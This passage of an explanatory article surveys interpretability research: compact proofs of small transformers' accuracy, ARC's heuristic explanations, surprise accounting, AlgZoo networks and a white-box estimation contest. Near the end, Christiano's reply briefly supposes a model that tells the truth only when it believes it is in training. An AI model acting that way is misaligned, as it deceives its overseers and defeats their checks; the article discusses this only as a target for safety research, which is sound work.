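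A shorter explanation also loses accuracy when the program examines parts of the model separately, because it can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose the last number is either A or B. With A, one part of the model adds 10 to the right answer's score and another part subtracts 10. With B, neither part changes the score. The total effect is always 0, but adding the first part's worst case (0, with B) to the second's (−10, with A) gives −10. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues move the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before looking for worst cases, which gives the correct total of 0 in this example. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

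### Small errors that might add up

The largest drop in the table, from 67.5% to 31.6%, comes from a part of the model that the researchers understood particularly well. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. This matrix is almost "rank one", which means that multiplying a single column of 64 values by a single row of 64 values nearly reproduces it. Singular values measure the sizes of the successive rank-one patterns that make up a matrix, and in the main model the first is about 7,440 and the second about 15. The column is almost constant and the row rises steadily, so under this pattern the model attends more to larger numbers, whatever the last number is.

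The model, however, stores this table only as four smaller matrices, and multiplying them together takes more operations than the most compact proofs allow. Gross and colleagues therefore removed the one or two strongest patterns from each matrix and handled those exactly. This left four matrices of small values that looked like random noise. The program then needs a limit on how much these remainders could change the attention scores when multiplied together.

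Suppose 64 errors of size *e* add up. If they all have the same sign, the total is 64*e*. If their signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √64 × *e* = 8*e*. A program meant to avoid the work of checking the signs has to allow for an error of 64*e*.

Multiplying matrices greatly widens the gap between the worst case and the typical case. If four matrices with 32 rows and columns contain only the values *e* and −*e*, each entry of their product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size *e*⁴. The worst case is 32,768*e*⁴, but with random signs the typical size is about 181*e*⁴, so the ratio between the two has grown from 8 to 181.

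Multiplying everything out gives the actual size of the error for the main model. It is measured as the largest difference between two errors in the same row, since such a difference could make the head give the wrong number a higher score. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on this scale, so the last column converts each limit into steps between numbers.

| How they limited the error | Limit | Steps between numbers |
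|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices, which gives the exact size | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Remove two patterns from each matrix and multiply out some of the remainders | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Limit the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 | about 400 |

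Only the methods that gave 97 and 2,732 need little enough computation for the most compact proofs. With a limit of 97, it remains possible that the errors make a number 14 below the largest look just as large. The largest number leads every smaller one by at least 14 in only about 40% of sequences, and it needs a slightly bigger lead to get clearly more attention. This roughly accounts for guarantees of about 30%.

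Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because they look random and nobody has found a pattern in them. They speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from one part of a network to the next. If so, even someone who understood everything systematic about a network could not give a short proof that the rest is harmless.

### Are the errors really random?

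Gross and colleagues tested this by replacing every entry in the four remainders with a random value, either by shuffling the existing entries or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. Over 100 samples, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so the errors in this model have some structure.

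The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that training leaves these larger errors in place because a large maximum is more likely to be far above the other numbers, so noise does less harm. The remainder that looked like noise therefore contained a little information about how the model was trained.

This structure does little to justify the worst-case assumption. Treating the errors as random would have underestimated the largest difference by about 30%, while the easily computed limit of 97 overestimates it more than fiftyfold. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace guarantees with estimates that assume no structure by default. But the test covered only one model, and checking that the randomness assumption was roughly right required multiplying out the matrices.

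### Does a weak guarantee mean a bad explanation?

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave worse guarantees. Gross and colleagues measure understanding by how many values a reader would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ values, one for each of 64 outputs on each of 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, mostly the entries of three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns. The most compact proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³.

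They explain the pattern as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. Among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. For example, guarantees from one of the simpler strategies tended to be higher for models whose attention table was closer to rank one, though closeness to rank one accounted for only about 41% of the variation. But people use more understanding mainly to write shorter proofs, which lose accuracy for other reasons.

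Gross and colleagues offer two interpretations of the loss of accuracy. One is that compression discards something unless the model happens to be perfectly compressible. The other is that weak guarantees reveal gaps in understanding, which better interpretability would fill. The copying step, which they could not shorten, provides some evidence for the second. The model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, and they did not understand the mechanism well enough to avoid multiplying out the matrices.

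For the attention scores, neither interpretation is quite right. The 67.5% and 31.6% proofs simplify attention in nearly the same way, and exact calculation shows that they leave out very little. Most of the difference comes from how much computation the program uses to check the omitted part. The guarantee of 31.6% is therefore low because nobody has a way to show with little computation how little the explanation misses, not because it misses 68% of the model's behaviour.

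The steepest drop in accuracy also saves very little computation on a model this small. All the sub-cubic proofs in the table take between 2 and 4 million operations, because the copying step takes the same number in each. The savings would matter in a larger model, where the number of operations in the fastest attention check grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

Filan pointed out in the interview that a model with guaranteed average accuracy could still have rare but dangerous failures. Gross replied that these proofs already divide the inputs into groups and find the worst case in each, so the same method could give a dangerous group much more weight. The guarantees might then be much weaker.

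### Shortening the explanation of a layer of neurons

The Max-of-K models have no neurons, and the nonlinear functions of neurons are harder to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a layer of 512 ReLU neurons in transformers that add numbers modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Earlier researchers had described this layer by brute force, running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers to find out what it computes.

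Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron responds to one main frequency *k* and has its own angle φ, and the angle with which it affects the output is almost exactly twice φ. Adding up the neurons for one frequency approximates

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers being added, *c* is a candidate answer and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle under the curve. The curve's value at the neuron's angle gives the height, and the neuron's weights give the width.

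This makes a short proof possible. ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|. The *x* term is linear and easy to compress. For the |*x*| term, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever the numbers are, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and position. A program can therefore use the spacing of the neurons to calculate an upper limit on the error for all 3,481 pairs at once.

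For the four frequencies in the main model, the limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size. A limit of 100% or more would have been worthless, so the explanation does compress the layer. But the actual error was only 3% to 5%. The program adds up the rectangles' errors as if they all had the same sign, whereas a stretch with too much area partly cancels a neighbouring stretch with too little. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The gap between the limit and the actual error has the same cause as in Max-of-K, although here nobody doubts that the errors have structure.

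The formula for the Pizza method explained only 86% of the variance in the network's scores, while the simpler Clock formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced this gap to something the earlier account had missed, a weaker second frequency in most neurons at twice the main one. This second frequency strengthens the right answer for the nearly opposite pairs on which the Pizza method is weak.

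### Using proofs to compare rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about how certain networks combine two permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for the same kind of network. One description relied on neurons that respond identically to every permutation in a set called a coset.

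Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller account, in which the neurons use small sets of points that the permutations rearrange among themselves. An idealised network that works this way is so symmetrical that running it on one pair of permutations is enough to check every pair. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network's outputs, and the difference between the networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

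The researchers trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third of the time of brute force. For most of the others, it guaranteed close to 0%. The researchers found that many of these networks lacked some of the structure the account requires. Some had settled on a poorer solution in training, and others were missing some of the expected neurons.

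Interventions had not exposed these problems. When Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier team's tests on a network that could not have been using the coset method, the results still supported that method. A good guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad one is weaker evidence against it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The coset account includes correct observations about individual neurons, and a more skilful proof might have used them to reach a better guarantee.

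### Compact proofs for language models

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of small network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once with a single set of features. If features never affected one another, a program could follow each feature through the model once instead of following every input.

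Nonlinear neurons violate the assumption that each feature's effect can be computed separately and then added. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one feature and −2 from another, it outputs 1, but applying the ReLU to each input separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3. The program has to allow for all such discrepancies in every layer, and for later layers amplifying them.

For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the resulting limits were informative within a single layer of neurons but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input from all features. Training crosscoders with a penalty on every feature except the strongest at each neuron raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss in how well they reproduced the model's activations. In the middle layer,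 a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

The penalty simplifies the crosscoder but doesn't change the model, so the crosscoder could learn a mechanism that the model does not have, as Olah's toy transcoder did. A compact proof should expose this mistake by giving a worse guarantee, but only once compact proofs can give non-trivial guarantees for whole models.

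In the interview, Gross suggested changing the network itself by training it further until the noise that does nothing is small enough to ignore. This would not work for noise from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so features stored along them should interfere very little. The obvious way to prove this is to compare every pair, which takes about 450 trillion comparisons for a dictionary of 30 million features. Gross proposed rearranging such features systematically so that a short argument could cover them all, and had not yet met an obstacle that seemed fundamental. The proof would then apply to the rearranged network, not the original.

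## When is an explanation complete, and how large a network has one?

A compact proof treats whatever an explanation leaves out as if it did the most harm possible, so a good explanation can still give a weak guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether an AI system is safe by analysing its weights, supported the work on compact proofs but thinks that provable guarantees will not work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) instead proposes keeping explanations mathematical without requiring proof.

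### Assuming no structure until someone finds some

It is hard to prove that something has no pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, for example, but mathematicians expect it because they know of no pattern in the digits and so treat them as random. ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. The estimate accounts for every known pattern and assumes there are no others. If someone later finds another pattern, the estimate changes, whereas a correct proof never needs revising.

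Interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image model, a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve-detecting neuron, and researchers explain the later neuron's behaviour by the connection between them. To prove this explanation, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the first neuron's effect. They assume there isn't one because nobody has found one. A heuristic explanation includes the same assumption in a calculation that produces a number.

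Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are, but an estimate can be too high. If the small errors in a network reinforced one another, a heuristic explanation would not account for this until someone noticed the pattern. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, but has no rule for when a search has been thorough enough.

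### Counting surprise

Compact proofs have separate scores for length and tightness. ARC's surprise accounting measures the corresponding properties of a heuristic explanation in bits, which can be added:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left over.

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false adds one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10.

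ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs are.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
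| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, which gives one bit per output and 256 bits in total. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. It also adds 1 bit to the total, since the gate could have been an AND.

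The NOT gates take more work to check. In the first layer, one half has a NOT gate wherever the other half lacks one, and in later layers the two halves match. Checking this takes 15 comparisons, or 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The total hardly changes, so at this stage the pattern seems barely worth knowing.

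It becomes useful once someone notices that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, which takes 7 more bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

The best explanation of this circuit happens to be a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

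### A test of completeness

To test whether there is a better explanation than the 23-bit one, ARC compares its total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Optimisation here measures how selective the process that chose the circuit was. In the example, the designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its negation. A random circuit with the same layout would meet all 23 conditions only once in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) tries, which corresponds to 23 bits of optimisation. This matches the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. An explanation with 107 bits of surprise would exceed the optimisation by 84 bits, a sign of undiscovered structure.

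The test is less exact for a neural network, because nobody knows how many bits of optimisation its training applied. That number can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, so an explanation with more surprise than that is certainly incomplete. To decide that an explanation is complete, however, we have to judge what training had to get right.

By this test, a lookup table is also a good enough explanation, but only when no other explanation has less total surprise. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone chose the right answers by tossing a coin. A table of the network's answers contains 1,000 bits of surprise. Only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks that answered at random would get them all right, so selecting this network also took about 1,000 bits, and the table is a complete explanation. Now suppose the answers follow a rule,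 the network uses it, and confirming this takes 60 bits. The table then has 940 bits more than it needs.

Some facts about a network may have no explanation beyond the individual cases. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs that outputs 1 for 49% of the input combinations. The output might depend only on the first ten inputs, with 49% of their 1,024 combinations happening to give a 1. A good explanation would include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, but it would not explain the 49%. Finding that figure would require checking the 1,024 cases.

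### Competing with random samples

ARC now relies more on a second, easier-to-apply measure of an explanation. For a network trained to perform well, ARC regards an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy or loss, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

The two methods treat untested inputs differently. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. Researchers run it on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time. The sampling estimate is then 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing known about the structure connects those 100 inputs with the other 924, so their expected average stays at 0. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation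 of this, and the mechanistic estimate can rise to 1 only when someone supplies it.

The reason for this caution is that training might produce a model that behaves well only on the inputs people are likely to try, though it seems excessive for an ordinary network. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer extends the rule to every part of the model. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, for example, a mechanistic estimate may not assume that they are correlated in general. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a borderline method qualifies.

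The measure itself is the average squared error for a given amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is *p*, the average squared error from *N* random samples is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*.

For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network should have an error no larger than that. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the comparison has to cover many networks.

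ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The principle requires estimates to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because otherwise the "explanation" could simply contain the answer.

Knowing a network's structure helps most when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network and counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about 3 million.

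### Ten parameters

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a more pragmatic approach. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as test cases for researchers who still wanted complete explanations. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained them on four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

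These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and carry the activations of their neurons from each step to the next. If *h* is the list of activations and *x* is the next number, the update is

new *h* = ReLU(*A* · *h* + *b* · *x*),

where *A* and *b* contain weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. The numbers come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero.

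The smallest network that ARC analysed in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. To see why it is so accurate, picture every possible pair of numbers as a point on a plane. ReLU neurons divide this plane into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is

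*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and vary between wedges. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. In each of these, the answer is right as long as the appropriate one of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger. The other two wedges contain the diagonal, so *a*₀ and *a*₁ have to be almost equal there, and they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

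This also predicts the error rate. The network's dividing line between the two answers misses the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two wedges, or 1/2,048 in total. A full circle is 2π radians, so the network should be wrong on about one in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
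|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights in *A* is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks that training probably had to make *a*₀ and *a*₁ almost equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, and it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The explanation also takes far less computation than sampling, since it needs only a handful of operations, while measuring such a low error rate would take tens of thousands of samples.

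ARC also learned from the analysis how to build a perfect version by hand. After that network reads both numbers, one neuron contains ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and the other contains ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). For the list 3, 5 these values are 2 and 0, which means the second number is larger and the first is the answer. The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights.

Checking the wedges one at a time works only because there are six. The number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the explanation soon contains more bits of surprise than the weights take to store. The next network ARC analysed has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. It required a different approach, so ARC used approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several similar cases, and produced two estimates of the accuracy that use different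 amounts of computation.

ARC tested the estimates on more than one network by adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one. It again built a better network by hand, which scores 99.99%.

### Where the explanation stops

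ARC's next case is a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Despite substantial effort, ARC could explain only part of it.

Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. They receive almost nothing from the other neurons, so they can be studied separately. At each step, they update approximately as follows:

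new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(*x* − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Neurons 6 and 7 compare the newest number with earlier ones. For a list that begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the idealised values are:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Largest so far (2 + 4) | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
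|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

After the third number, neuron 7 shows that 0.3 is 0.9 below the largest number so far, 1.2. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the newest one. Without the 1.2, the largest number is 0.5, which is 0.2 above 0.3. Neuron 1 does something similar but leaves out the number two places before the newest. These maximums are useful because when the largest number in a list is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

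ARC took this idea further by building a 22-neuron network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It gets 99% of lists right, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one. The handmade network also doesn't explain why the trained network does worse. The trained network gets 47 lists in 1,000 wrong, compared with about 10 for the handmade network, so at least 37 of those 47 errors occur on lists that the handmade network gets right.

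Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, so they don't separate into small groups like the first five. The account of those five is only approximate. If the weights that preserve the running maximum were 0.98 instead of 1, a 2.0 at the start of the list would fade to about 1.67 by the tenth number, and a 1.8 at that point would look larger. ARC has not worked out how errors like this add up, and they matter more in neurons that perform more complicated calculations.

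For these reasons, ARC considers the explanation incomplete. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling, and would regard success as a major breakthrough. It expects the solution to combine studying individual neurons with using symmetries, and to rely mainly on an algorithm instead of analysis by hand. Fully understanding the network, in the sense of surprise accounting, would be even harder.

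### What readers found

At least two readers took up the challenge. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, the last of which ARC had not described, and found a simple formula for what each of them receives from the network's previous state:

*a* · *M* + *b* · max(*S*, 0),

where *M* is the largest number so far and *S* is the second-largest. The values of *a* and *b* differ between neurons and depend on how many steps ago the largest number appeared. The formula had an R² of 0.992, meaning that it captured 99.2% of the variation, though this fell to about 0.95 for some subsets.

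The reader acknowledged that this explanation was far from complete by ARC's standards. It left ten neurons unexamined, did not cover how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern. Even with an R² of 0.992, the typical error is about 9% as large as the typical variation in the quantity being fitted, and with an R² of 0.95 it is about 22%. Errors of that size could change the answer when two numbers in the list are close.

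When the second reader, Martin Keane, set all but the two largest input numbers to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron badly damaged the network, so it needs the unexplained neurons too.

Keane then described how the network could store a position. As it reads more numbers, its activations move along a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle they have reached into a position in the list. An adjustment about a quarter of the size distinguishes whether the largest or second-largest number comes first. ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them as the network ran. It thought Keane seemed to be getting close.

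Keane next did a calculation based on which neurons are active at each stage. Given these, every ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the remaining steps combine into a single linear operation. This calculation is closer to a deduction from the weights, but it takes only the two largest numbers as inputs, and with those alone the network makes no mistakes. To predict an accuracy of 95.3% instead of 100%, it would also have to include the eight numbers that cause the errors.

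### Progress on networks that have learned nothing

ARC's later progress has mostly been on networks with random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is to estimate the output of an untrained network, and the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, is to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

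*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of the base case. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of neuron layers, when the inputs come from a normal distribution. For a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

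A whole network has no such simple formula, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues approximately describe the activations at each layer using cumulants. These statistics include the neurons' averages, variances and correlations, as well as terms that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule, and an approximation handles the ReLUs. The estimate is the average at the last layer. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

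This method outperformed sampling on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer. The researchers proved that it also beats sampling on networks with smoother activation functions when the layers are wide enough.

Depth is a problem for the method. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that with *L* hidden layers, *n* neurons per layer and cumulants up to order *K*, the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. The ratio *L*/*n* is 1/64 for their four-layer networks, but 1/8 for 32-layer networks of the same width.

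In 2026 ARC opened the problem to others through a contest (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The contestant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* (2026) that one team experimented with an impossible version of the standard analytic method, in which the exact value replaced every approximation, and that it would still have come only about fifth. The second phase, which closed to entries in October 2026, used wider and shallower networks, with the ratio of depth to width back to 1/64, to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

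Little of this carries over directly to the 432-parameter network. The estimates for random networks assume that the weights are not coordinated, but training selects weights that work together. Recurrent networks are also harder because they use the same weights at every step, and ARC expects even random ones to be much harder than random MLPs. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate.

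It may also be impossible to find the structure from the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If training could scramble a network in the same way, analysing its weights would not reveal its structure. ARC therefore hopes to record each piece of structure as it forms during training, and thinks this might take about as much computation as the training itself.

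In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

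### Does anyone have to understand it?

A good estimate of a network's loss may not help anyone understand the network, an objection ARC largely accepts. *Competing with sampling* describes explanations written in a formal language, which an algorithm reads to calculate the estimate. These explanations might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. *AlgZoo* concludes that ARC's approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

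ARC can estimate the average outputs of random networks very accurately, even though these networks have learned nothing for a person to understand. In the 432-parameter network, people can follow what five of the neurons do and can build a better network from the same idea, but they cannot deduce how often the original is right. Researchers achieved both human understanding and an accurate estimate only for the smallest networks.

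The contest has a clearer example of an estimate that nobody understands. According to jamesrahenry, two teams independently found that multiplying an analytic method's result by a constant slightly below 1 made their estimates about three times better, and nobody could derive the constant. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, and state that ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models. So ARC wants people to understand the estimation method, even if they cannot follow the explanation of a particular network.

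Whether this is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe needs a reliable number, and an explanation that no one can read could provide it. A plausible story is also less likely to meet ARC's standard than to satisfy a human reader, as the handmade network shows. But someone must first define catastrophe precisely, and the number covers only what that definition includes. A person who understands a mechanism, by contrast, may notice a danger that nobody thought to ask about. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

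Christiano answers that a mechanistic explanation would be useful for more than one number. If it showed why a model's answers are accurate in training, researchers could also use it to predict when the answers would stop being accurate, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An explanation that did this would answer much of the objection, but ARC has not yet produced anything like it for a trained network.

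A complete explanation does not have to be short. The matching sampling principle allows its length to grow in proportion to the number of weights in the network, so an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters could be too long for anyone to read.

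## Can the workings of a large language model be summarised briefly?

Researchers have produced short, well-tested accounts of some individual behaviours of language models, but nobody has produced one of a whole large model. Some critics think nobody ever will, because a model that contains a great deal of information about the world can't be much simpler than that information.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe, and no such list for Go

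*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) illustrates the problem with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules, ranked by importance, to be unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, although writers of instruction books have long tried. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that after someone has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

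Suppose that good play takes a million rules and that each rule's contribution is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The top ten rules then provide about 20% of the total benefit, and the top thousand about 52%, but reaching 99% takes roughly 866,000 rules. With a tail this heavy, a summary limited to the top thousand rules would lose nearly half the benefit, even though almost every rule contributes very little by itself.

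Lillicrap and Kording also argue from the number of possible games, but this argument is weaker, because a huge number of cases does not rule out a short description. They count only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, and get 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so knowledge that rules out half of them is almost useless. But in Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, one short rule about the heap sizes wins from every winnable position, however large the heaps are. The better evidence about Go is that people have searched for a short description and failed to find one.

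Much of what people know cannot be derived from general rules. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. At only a kilobyte per category, that knowledge would fill 30 megabytes, or about five million words, and they suggest that the real amount could be megabytes per category. A network that matches all of this human knowledge has to store these facts.

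By contrast, fewer than 100 lines of code can define an image-recognition network and how it learns. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend explaining networks by their architecture, loss, learning rule and data. This sometimes works well, as when OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training. But nobody could tell from Claude 3.5 Haiku's training code that the model adds numbers using two parallel paths instead of carrying digits.

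Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved that a short description is impossible, and they accept that someone may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom, and many neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life.

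They also propose a demanding test, which is that a useful description would let researchers write a powerful network directly as ordinary code, without training it. The Alignment Research Center's handmade networks pass this test, but only on tasks such as finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Would a short description make the weights unnecessary?

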